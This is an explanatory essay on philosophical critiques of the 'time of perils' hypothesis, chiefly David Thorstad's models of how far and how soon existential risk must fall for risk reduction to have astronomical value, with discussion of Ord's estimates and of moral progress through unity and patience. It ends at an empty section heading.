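# Critiques of the claim that existential risk will soon fall sharply

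## The claim that existential risk is high now and will soon fall

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity faces a high risk of extinction or permanent collapse now, that this risk will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries, and that it will then stay low. Many people who work on preventing such catastrophes accept some version of it. Since 2022 the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that their work lacks most of the enormous value they claim for it unless risk falls early and very far. He has also argued that the usual reasons for expecting such a fall are weak.

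### The terms of the debate

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second war was many times worse, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) starts from this comparison and describes how some of Parfit's followers concluded from it that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important.

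Most of this literature uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The second half of the definition covers outcomes that people survive. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction. Thorstad's models simplify the definition by treating every existential catastrophe as extinction, so that nothing of value comes after one.

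Per-century risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century, assuming humanity survives to its start. This risk compounds quickly. If it stays at 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century, a 64% chance for two, about 33% for five and about 11% for ten.

Longtermism is roughly the view that the best things people can do now are best mainly because of their effects on the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave a stricter version in 2021. They claimed that in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. To support this claim, longtermists need an example of something a person can do today with such effects, and they most often point to reducing existential risk.

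They usually make two further claims. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, far above that of work on poverty or global health. Existential risk pessimism holds that existential risk this century is very high, which Thorstad puts at 20%. Thorstad's main result is that pessimism counts against the astronomical value thesis, even though people should normally do more about a large danger than about a small one. If every century carries a 20% risk, averting a catastrophe in this one only gets humanity to the next dangerous century, and the long future that gave the effort its value will probably never arrive. The best way he can find for pessimists to keep the thesis is to claim that the danger will pass.

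### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, a book from the 1990s, he imagined a sequence of events that might occur on many planets. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and then a species discovers science and very quickly gains the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan blamed the danger on people having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In this passage, he did not say when the perils would end or estimate how safe civilizations would be afterward.

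In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit discussed a related idea, the "hinge of history", according to which we live at an especially influential time. The two ideas are distinct, though easily confused. A century can be influential without being dangerous, for instance if people set up institutions that then last for millennia. And if the centuries after a dangerous one are just as dangerous, surviving it does little to secure humanity's future, so it need not be very influential.

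In *The Precipice*, Ord dates the start of this temporary danger and assigns probabilities to it. He told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that humanity has faced natural risks such as asteroids for its whole history of some two hundred thousand years, and that the situation changed only in the twentieth century. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) likewise describes the atomic age as the first time that the threat from within humanity exceeded the threats from nature.

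The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now, will soon fall to a low level (after a perilous period of a few centuries), and will then stay low permanently. It is conditional on humanity's survival, so a person can accept it and still expect humanity to die out before the safe period begins.

Some versions of the claim are weaker. *Time of perils*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), defines the hypothesis as the view that we now live in a period of unusually high existential risk. Someone could accept that view and expect the next period to be only somewhat safer, which would not support the astronomical value thesis. The same entry also quotes a stronger version, which is the one that matters for Thorstad's argument. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that the rate of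 existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilization survives. He gives seven reasons, including cheap detection of pathogens, settlement of space and AI that blocks other, hostile AI.

### The estimates and what they cover

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The breakdown by cause below draws on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and *High risk, low reward*.

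| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with those of people | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity (dystopias, nanotechnology and a few more) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
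| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like) | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The first four rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than one in six, as can happen with such round numbers. They account for nearly all of the risk, and AI alone accounts for more than half of the total. Nuclear war, climate change and all natural risks together come to about one in 500. So anyone who accepts Ord's numbers and expects a steep fall mainly has to explain how the danger from AI, engineered pathogens and things nobody has thought of yet will end.

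Ord warns readers not to treat his figures as objective or precise, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, a forum writer who admires the book, found even that range surprisingly narrow. Asteroid risk can be estimated from observations and fairly good models, but most of the other causes have nothing comparable, and uncertainty about their order of magnitude may be justified. A high estimate can also be too high by a larger factor than it can be too low, since a risk of one in ten could be a hundred times smaller but not a hundred times larger. It is also unclear whether the AI figure covers only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner.

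Ord's opinion has also changed since then. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture given four years after the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Writers often cite two older estimates alongside Ord's. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, participants gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilization had a 50% chance of collapsing by the same date. The three estimates cover different outcomes. The conference figure is for extinction only, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. Rees's figure is for collapse, from which a civilization may recover, so his 50% does not imply a higher existential risk than Ord's one in six.

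All three estimates are judgments about roughly one century. Nobody derived them from a record of past centuries or offered them as the rate for future ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord also gives about even odds that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. A constant risk of one in six per century would push the chance of survival below a half within four centuries and eventually toward zero. For Ord's two figures to fit together, the combined risk across all the centuries after this one can be only about 40%, so he already expects a large fall. Thorstad's 20% is likewise a round number for this century, and the two sides disagree about whether it also holds for the thirtieth.

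### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks, which helps explain why existential risk might fall. A state risk builds up for as long as some condition lasts. For example, while humanity lives on one planet and cannot deflect a large asteroid, every further century adds to the chance of a fatal collision. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing through a change. The standard example is the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people, and *State vs step risk*, another entry in the forum's wiki, calls it perhaps the clearest one. If the first such systems turn out to be safe, humanity has run that risk once, and more time does not add to it.

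Time spent exposed to a state risk is bad, so people should get out of the risky condition as fast as they can. With a transition risk, there is no general presumption for or against delay, because going slowly may make the transition safer.

The distinction between state risks and transition risks matters even more for the hypothesis. If most of today's danger comes from a few transitions, risk should drop once they are over, even if nobody becomes wiser. The wiki entry argues that most existential risk probably does come from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks tend to be transition risks and make up most of the total.

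That inference is weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons are human-made and were invented by the end of the 1940s, but the danger has persisted, rising and falling with relations between states. Knowledge of how to build a deadly pathogen would presumably persist too. Even risks that exist only during a transition will keep per-century risk high if new transitions keep coming, each with its own chance of disaster. Anyone who believes in the time of perils must therefore think that dangerous inventions will run out, or at least that humanity will be much better prepared for later ones.

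### Unlikely, or only unsupported?

Thorstad first set out his critique in March 2022 in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper of Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute. The paper extends Ord and Thomas Adamczewski's simple model of the value of reducing risk. Thorstad posted a shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum that August and published a revised version, *High risk, low reward*, in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023.

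Thorstad grants his opponents two things that other critics of the astronomical value thesis attack: its ethics, including the view that a world with more good lives in it is a better world, and the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. He argues throughout that pessimists' own assumptions create problems for their position. In the working paper and the article, he then examines growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space as reasons to expect the danger to pass, and finds none of them strong enough.

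Thorstad's conclusion from this varies in strength. In the working paper, he calls the hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract, claims "good reason to doubt" it in the introduction, and concludes only that the three arguments are "inconclusive". In the journal article, he settles on "not well supported" and again ends with "inconclusive". But in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a guest post for an Oxford ethics blog that summarises the article under the same title, he returns to the stronger claim that the hypothesis is "unlikely to be true".

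Showing that the arguments for a claim fail does not show that the claim is false or even improbable, though readers of the debate often confuse the two. Suppose a friend gives three reasons why a certain company will go bankrupt this year, and none of them survives questioning. The listener should return to whatever probability bankruptcy had before the friend spoke. For most companies that probability is low, so the listener can safely conclude that the prediction is unlikely. But the starting probability that existential risk is high now and will soon fall is disputed. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a lack of good arguments for this hypothesis cannot by itself push its probability below 10%, unless there are strong arguments for some alternative, such as that risk rose in the twentieth century and will never come down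 again.

Besides rebutting other people's arguments, Thorstad's papers offer a positive reason to expect that risk will not fall. Pessimists think that risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning future risk should be higher than today's, and pessimists need to explain how humanity will learn to manage it. This reason is not decisive, because better technology also means better vaccines and better detection, and the argument gives no grounds for thinking that destructive technology will advance faster than protective technology.

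Thorstad also leaves out, in a footnote that the article repeats, the argument that advanced AI could end the perilous period, for example by placing civilization under a single agency able to manage existential risks. He says that the answer depends on conceptual and empirical questions that are hard to address in the space of a paper. That is a fair reason for the omission, but it limits what the paper can conclude. AI is the largest risk in Ord's table, and longtermists often say it will make humanity safe. Without examining this argument, the paper cannot show that the hypothesis is probably false, even if the other three arguments fail. Even the conclusion that the hypothesis is "not well supported" holds only when the AI argument is set aside.

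## How far and how soon risk would have to fall

The value of surviving this century depends on the risks that come afterward, and Thorstad works out how with a model simple enough to check by hand.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts with a model from Ord, which he calls the Simple Model. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value comes after an extinction.

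Humanity collects v for a century only if it reaches the end of that century. Its chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, its chance of getting through the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, which weights each century's value by the chance of reaching its end, is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The list never ends, but each term is smaller than the last by the same factor, so the total is finite. At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, as much as four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

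Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and can do nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, because the outlook in this model is the same at the start of every century. Those two amounts add up to v/r, so the cut is worth

fr × v/r = fv

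The value of a given proportional cut in risk does not depend here on the level of risk. When risk is 20%, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v. When risk is 0.1%, the same proportional cut adds a hundredth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 1,000v. The cut is worth 0.1v in both cases. Pessimists have more risk to remove but a less valuable future to save, and here the two effects cancel exactly.

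The formula also implies that eliminating all of this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth. Its value is a trillionth of v, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty. With eight billion people alive for a hundred years, v is about 800 billion years of life, and a trillionth of that is roughly ten months.

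A century of human life is still a very large unit. On the same figures, cutting the risk by one part in a million is worth about 800,000 years of life, and whether that is worth doing depends on the cost. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but not astronomically valuable.

### Attempts to repair the model

One objection to the Simple Model is that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so perhaps we should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. If f now stands for an absolute cut, from r to r − f, its value is fv/r. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005v when risk is 20% and 0.5v when risk is 0.2%. This is worse for pessimists, because the same cut is worth less when risk is higher. The value still cannot exceed v, because nobody can remove more risk than there is.

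A more promising repair is to drop the assumption that every century has the same value. Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilization spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

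| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of reducing existential risk for everyone, but far more for optimists. Under quadratic growth, the same reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much to someone who puts the risk at 0.2% as to someone who puts it at 20%. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth will happen, since demographers project a shrinking population and the expansion would have to start soon and continue for many centuries. He considers endless exponential growth even less plausible. At 2.1% a year, today's income of about $12,000 per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

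All the curves in the table start from today's value and take many centuries to climb far above it, and at 20% risk humanity seldom lasts that long. If every century after this one were instead worth a million times as much as this one, a 10% cut in risk now would be worth about 80,000v, even with risk otherwise stuck at 20% forever. Very fast growth can therefore make cutting risk now very valuable without a later fall in risk, but only if value rises enormously within a century or two. It would be odd for risk to stay the same through such growth, though the models do not rule it out.

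The last repair gives up the assumption that people today can affect only this century's risk. Perhaps they could found institutions that keep risk down for a long time. Abolishing all risk for the next N centuries would be worth Nv in the Simple Model, which is modest unless N is huge. A cut of f in every century from now on would be worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value rises without limit as the cut approaches 100%. A permanent 99.5% cut would bring risk down from 20% to 0.1% and be worth 995v. But an action that did this would end the time of perils, so anyone who claims to have found one must explain why risk would fall so far and stay there.

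### The time of perils model

The remaining option is to let risk fall whatever people do about this century's danger. In Thorstad's version, risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a lower level r_l forever. V_SAFE is the value of the future once the perilous period is over. It follows the same formula as before with the lower risk put in:

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

This makes the safe future worth 99v if post-peril risk is 1% per century, 999v if it is 0.1% and 9,999v if it is 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

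fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N − 1)·V_SAFE

The first term covers what humanity gains during the perilous period, and it cannot exceed fv. The second is the main term. The cut adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)^(N − 1), and if it does, it gets V_SAFE. With risk at 20% during the perilous period, a 10% cut in this century's risk has the following value.

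| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

In the prose of both the working paper and the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mistakenly writes that with two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. His formula and table give 16. The figure of 160 is for a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

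Thorstad concludes from the table that the perilous period must be short and post-peril risk must be very low. Each further perilous century multiplies the main term by 0.8, so about ten more centuries cancel out a tenfold reduction in post-peril risk. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead after that, with someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year. The first person should put great effort into surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

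The second condition is also hard to meet. The 0.01% in the bottom row is as low as Ord's estimate for all natural risks together. To reach it, humanity would have to eliminate every risk of its own making, or reduce the natural ones as well. Thorstad never says how many centuries' worth of value counts as astronomical, so there is no single target. If a 10% cut had to be worth 1,000v to qualify, post-peril risk would have to be about one in 62,000 per century after a two-century perilous period, and about one in 370,000 after a ten-century one.

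Those targets assume that value does not grow, and growth after the perils makes the second condition much easier to meet. Under Thorstad's own growth formulas, if there are two perilous centuries, post-peril risk is 1%, and value starts growing from today's level when the perils end, the cut is worth about 158v with linear growth and about 31,500v with quadratic growth. This casts doubt on his claim that once post-peril risk approaches even 1%, it becomes very hard to see how further changes to the model could make the cut very valuable. With fifty perilous centuries and the same quadratic growth, the cut is worth less than 1v, so the need for an early end to the danger holds up better than the second condition when value grows.

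### Does pessimism lower the value of reducing risk?

In *Summary*, a short account of the article for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. This holds in some of Thorstad's models but not in others.

In every model where an action affects only this century's risk, the value of cutting that risk by a fraction f is f times this century's risk times the value of surviving the century. A higher risk this century raises that value, while higher risks in later centuries lower it by making survival worth less. The Simple Model uses a single number, r, for the risk in every century, so anyone using it who is pessimistic about this century must be equally pessimistic about all later ones. But Thorstad defines existential risk pessimism as a view about this century only.

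The time of perils model partly separates the two. With f and r_l fixed, the main term varies with r(1 − r)^(N − 1), and its slope with respect to r is

(1 − r)^(N − 2) × (1 − Nr)

The slope is positive as long as N is less than 1/r, which means a perilous period shorter than five centuries at 20% risk, or shorter than six at Ord's one in six. Within that range, people who think the present is more dangerous should value a given relative cut more highly. The next table shows the main term for a 10% cut when post-peril risk is 0.01%.

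| Risk during the perilous period | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2v | 2v | 2v | 1.9v |
| 2% | 19.6v | 18.4v | 16.7v | 13.6v |
| 20% | 160v | 82v | 26.8v | 2.9v |

With two perilous centuries, raising the risk from 2% to 20% multiplies the value by eight. With ten, the value peaks at a risk of 10%, but the pessimist at 20% still has more reason to act than the optimist at 2%. The slogan is true of those two only in the last column, where the optimist has more reason to act because humanity is very unlikely to survive twenty centuries at 20% risk each.

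A defender of the slogan can go back to absolute cuts. If an action removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, the main term in the action's value is proportional to (1 − r)^(N − 1), which falls as r rises whenever the perilous period lasts more than one century. If the period lasts two centuries, an optimist who puts r at 2% values the same absolute cut only about 23% more than a pessimist who puts it at 20%. If it lasts ten centuries, the optimist values the cut more than six times as much.

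Part of the disagreement is about how hard risk is to reduce. If a given budget removes a fixed share of the risk, believing that risk is high during a short perilous period strengthens the case for spending it. If the budget removes the same number of percentage points however high the risk is, pessimism weakens the case, though only slightly when the period is short. The models cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. The first seems more likely for a neglected danger with some obvious precautions left to take, since those precautions would probably prevent more catastrophes when the risk is higher.

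### Dangers that return and efforts that fade

Thorstad's models cover only a few of the ways risk could develop. *How bad would human extinction be?*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, uses Ord's model to calculate the value of reducing risk in 20 scenarios, each combining a path for risk with a path for value. The new paths include risk that keeps falling toward zero and value that grows logistically, which means it grows fast at first and then levels off.

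In all 20 scenarios the value of reducing risk is finite, even over an endless future. Rethink Priorities concludes that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot overshadow the rest, but this does not follow, because a finite number can be large enough to dominate an average. The other main finding, which matters more here, is that vast value appears in only some of the scenarios, each of which depends on a whole set of assumptions.

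One of the new paths for risk, the report's Great Filters Hypothesis, generalizes the time of perils. It holds that humanity will face a number of periods of unusually high risk, and the time of perils is the special case with only one. The general version is more plausible simply because it allows more possibilities, but it can be much worse for the astronomical value thesis. In the most favorable cell of Thorstad's table, where two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 160v. If another two centuries at 20% followed every hundred safe ones, the same cut would be worth only about 4v. Risk therefore has to stay low after it falls, and even a hundred safe centuries would not prove that it will.

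Rethink Priorities also emphasizes persistence, meaning how long an effort to reduce risk keeps working. Thorstad considers effects that last one century and effects that last forever, but most real efforts would fall somewhere between. The report finds that great value requires fairly high persistence, which may be implausible, and that extra persistence brings diminishing returns. In the Simple Model, at 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth 0.1v if it lasts one century, 0.35v if it lasts five, and 0.48v if it lasts ten. A permanent cut is worth only slightly more, 0.56v, because humanity will probably not be around to enjoy the later benefits.

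Making a reduction in risk last adds much more value if the danger is going to end. If the perilous period lasts five centuries and risk then falls to 0.01%, a 10% cut in risk this century alone is worth 82v, while a cut that lasts all five centuries is worth about 430v. An institution that survived for five hundred years would be unusual, but far less so than one that survived for a million.

*Charting the precipice*, a companion report by David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, examines the assumptions behind one popular version of the claim that risk will soon fall sharply, rather than the model's numbers. In this version, AI systems that reliably act as people intend end the danger, and the future they protect is so valuable that reducing existential risk outweighs every other cause. Bernard lists 18 premises that this case may need: six about high risk now, five about AI lowering the risk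 and keeping it low, five about a large and good future, and two about the moral theory that makes such a future count for so much.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, a person who gave each of them a 75% chance would have to give the whole case a 0.56% chance. At 50% each, the result is 0.00038%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration. Many of the premises are likely to be true or false together, some may be unnecessary, and multiplying a long string of guesses tends to produce numbers that are too small. He still thinks it reasonable to have low credence in the case.

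The figures also cover much more than the time of perils hypothesis. The last seven premises are about how good the future would be and how much that matters, and a person could reject all seven and still expect risk to fall. Pessimists already accept that risk is high now, so for them the disputed step depends on the five premises about AI lowering the risk and keeping it low. At 75% each, the chance that all five are true is about 24%, which is a serious reason for doubt but far from a refutation.

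### From centuries to dollars

A century of human life is an awkward unit for deciding where to give money. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates of the benefits of reducing risk. One of the three mistakes concerns population forecasts, and the other two concern the level of risk.

The first of these is to confuse the risk in each century with the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer period. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 lives still to come. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that the calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over all ten million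 centuries. If the risk is constant, it must be below about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. (The paper prints 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%, so lowering the cumulative risk by even a millionth of a percentage point would require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

Bostrom's calculation roughly holds if later centuries are safe, because removing a millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk then lowers the cumulative risk by nearly as much. But the risk in those later centuries would have to be extremely low. At 0.01% per century, the best case in Thorstad's table, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. For even odds, the risk would have to be about 7 in 100 million per century.

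The other mistake is to ignore background risk, the other dangers that could end the future a project is trying to save. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three ways of estimating the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year.

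He then adds a total existential risk of 20% per century from all causes. At that level of risk, humanity will almost certainly die of something else long before the million years have passed, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. This assumes that the money lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000, hundreds of times that of the health charities. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, that cost falls to between $1,800 and $5,000.

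In this paper Thorstad largely sets the time of perils hypothesis aside, but his figures can be used to estimate its effect. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, and the money reduces biological risk in this century only, the cost falls to between about $35 and $99 per year of life, which is slightly better than the health charities. The expected fall in risk means that the same $250 billion buys about a thousand times as many years of life.

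## Moral progress and better institutions

A fall in risk as large as those calculations require must have a cause, and the oldest candidate is that people will become wiser. On this view, the present is so dangerous because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, but wisdom will catch up, and a wiser humanity will cut existential risk by orders of magnitude and keep it low. Pessimists can easily accept that power has outgrown wisdom. Proponents must still explain why risk would fall two-hundredfold, from 20% per century to 0.1%, or two-thousandfold, to 0.01%.

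### From Sagan's warning to Ord's virtues

Sagan mostly offered a warning. If people keep accumulating "only power and not wisdom", he wrote, "we will surely destroy ourselves". This warning could be true even if people never become wiser. He came closer to a prediction in a passage of *Pale Blue Dot* reproduced on the web page *A Pale Blue Dot*. He expected people to have changed by the time they can settle the nearest other planetary systems, because many generations will have passed and necessity will have changed them. Neither reason indicates when the change would happen, and the first suggests a change too slow for the short perilous period that Thorstad's model requires.

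Bostrom was more cautious. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, he wrote that "an optimist could expect" humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Thorstad replies that these moderate and familiar trends might lead people to take existential risk more seriously, but are very unlikely to end the danger on their own. He adds that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist, and that even this optimist does not claim greater sanity would be enough.

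Ord gives the most developed version of this argument. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its judgment, and says it lacks civilizational virtues such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion and unity. Thorstad reads Ord as saying that humanity will acquire these virtues as it matures and will then act to reduce risk.

### Can a civilization grow up?

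Ord treats humanity as a single agent, made up of everyone who ever lives, because this reveals some strengths and weaknesses that no individual has. Sandberg (2025) gives the example of climate change in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. Nobody really wants climate change and no individual could cause it, but humanity as a whole is causing it. Groups can also do better than their members. Individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but the routines of science slowly weed those mistakes out. So Ord can hope for a more patient humanity without expecting the average person to become more patient. He told Fitch that humanity can gain the wisdom it needs only through new institutions, and that it "remains to be seen" which ones would help most.

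Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have virtues. On the loosest account that Sandberg discusses, a group has a virtue if it reliably behaves in the right way. A stricter account also requires its members to commit to the goal because it is good. A market that makes everyone richer meets only the looser standard, since the traders are acting in their own interest. Sandberg concludes that a civilization could be virtuous in principle, but that humanity has little control over its collective actions today because no authority has power over states.

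This makes Ord's idea coherent without making it a forecast. People expect an adolescent to mature because billions of others have done so, usually with adults around to help, but humanity is the only known case of its kind. Sandberg says that a civilization can learn a virtue or turn away from it. He also argues that humanity has something like free will, borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict new ideas and that these ideas can change the course of history. If Popper was right, it is hard to see how anyone could know that humanity will grow wise.

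Ord says that one could treat these virtues simply as "a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character and suggesting remedies". Someone can suggest remedies in this way without predicting that humanity will adopt them. Thorstad's main complaint applies when people use the analogy to make predictions. He finds that neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what wisdom is, why it should grow dramatically, or how it would make risk fall so soon and so far.

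In a 2019 talk, Ord argued that the dangerous period should be short because humanity cannot survive many centuries at the current level of risk. Within a few centuries, it will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. This limits how long the danger can last, but it does not show which outcome is more likely. Surviving a few centuries would not prove that risk had fallen either, since humanity could simply have been lucky.

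### Unity

Thorstad tests Ord's proposal on two of the virtues, starting with unity. A united world would care about the safety of all people and their descendants, while a nation cares mainly about its own. If a nation has 5% of the world's people, uniting it with the rest multiplies its constituency by twenty, so Thorstad concludes that existential safety could become at most twenty times as important to it. He grants that this is a lot, but it is far less than the pessimist needs. Even if risk fell in the same proportion, it would only drop from 20% to 1%, the least favorable level of post-peril risk in his table.

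Thorstad writes that many nations have at least 5% of the world's population. Only India and China do. The United States has about 4%, so the world's population is about 24 times as large, and Britain has less than 1%, which makes the factor about 120. For the largest powers, though, a factor of twenty is about right or even too high, since China's is only about six.

A bigger problem is that the bound limits how much a united world would care about safety, while risk could fall by a smaller or larger factor. If halving a risk always takes twice the spending, a government that weighs the cost against the danger would respond to a stake twenty times as large by spending about 4.5 times as much, which would cut the risk by only the same factor. But suppose a defense that costs 10 units would remove a danger completely, and that this is worth 100 units to the world. A nation with a 5% share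 of the benefit gains only 5 units, so it will not pay for the defense alone, which is the usual problem with public goods. A united world would pay, and this risk would fall to zero.

The bound also leaves out rivalry between nations. Nations build weapons and rush dangerous technologies partly because they fear one another, and a united humanity would not have that motive. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, which is one in 1,000, because hostility between great powers makes other dangers worse too.

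To combine the two effects, suppose that unity removes all the risk from rivalry and that the larger constituency cuts the rest by a factor of twenty. If rivalry accounts for a tenth of the risk, a 20% risk falls to 0.9%. For it to fall to 0.1%, rivalry would have to account for 90% of the risk, and for 0.01%, 99%. Rivalry is broader than war, so someone who thinks that competition drives most of the danger from AI and engineered pathogens could reasonably put its share well above a tenth. The total reduction could therefore be much greater than twentyfold, but Thorstad's conclusion holds unless rivalry causes nearly all of the danger or the remaining risks prove cheap to eliminate.

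Unity also has dangers. A single world government could become a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Sandberg warns that a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, might be good at reducing risk and still be "profoundly unvirtuous". Ord also does not rely on unity lasting. He told Fitch that humanity has never been more united, but that settling other planets or evolving in different directions could divide it again.

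### Patience

Future people cannot vote, and short election cycles reward politicians for quick results. One remedy is to give future people official representatives. Ord suggested to Fitch that seats in the US Senate or the British House of Lords could go to ombudspersons for future generations. Thorstad agrees that such reforms can help and credits some with drawing more attention to climate change. But he doubts that reforms could lead a mostly impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. He expects voters might well reject any government much more patient than they are.

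The record of these offices partly supports him. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse about five years later. Hungary set up an independent commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales appointed its first commissioner in 2016 and has kept the office. On the other hand, voters in many countries put up with independent central banks and constitutional courts, which exist partly to stop governments from acting on short-term impulses. Voters seem willing to let such bodies put long-term interests first when the task is narrow and the sacrifice is modest.

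If pessimists are right about the danger, reducing risk may not take much patience at first. At 20% per century, someone with forty years left to live has about an 8.5% chance of dying in an existential catastrophe. Even a completely selfish voter should pay a good deal to reduce that. At 0.1% per century, the same person's chance is one in 2,500, and at 0.01% it is one in 25,000. By then voters have little selfish reason to reduce risk any further. Impatient voters could therefore bring risk part of the way down, but most of the astronomical value comes from the last part of the reduction, which requires concern for people in the far future.

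### How fast and how lasting is progress?

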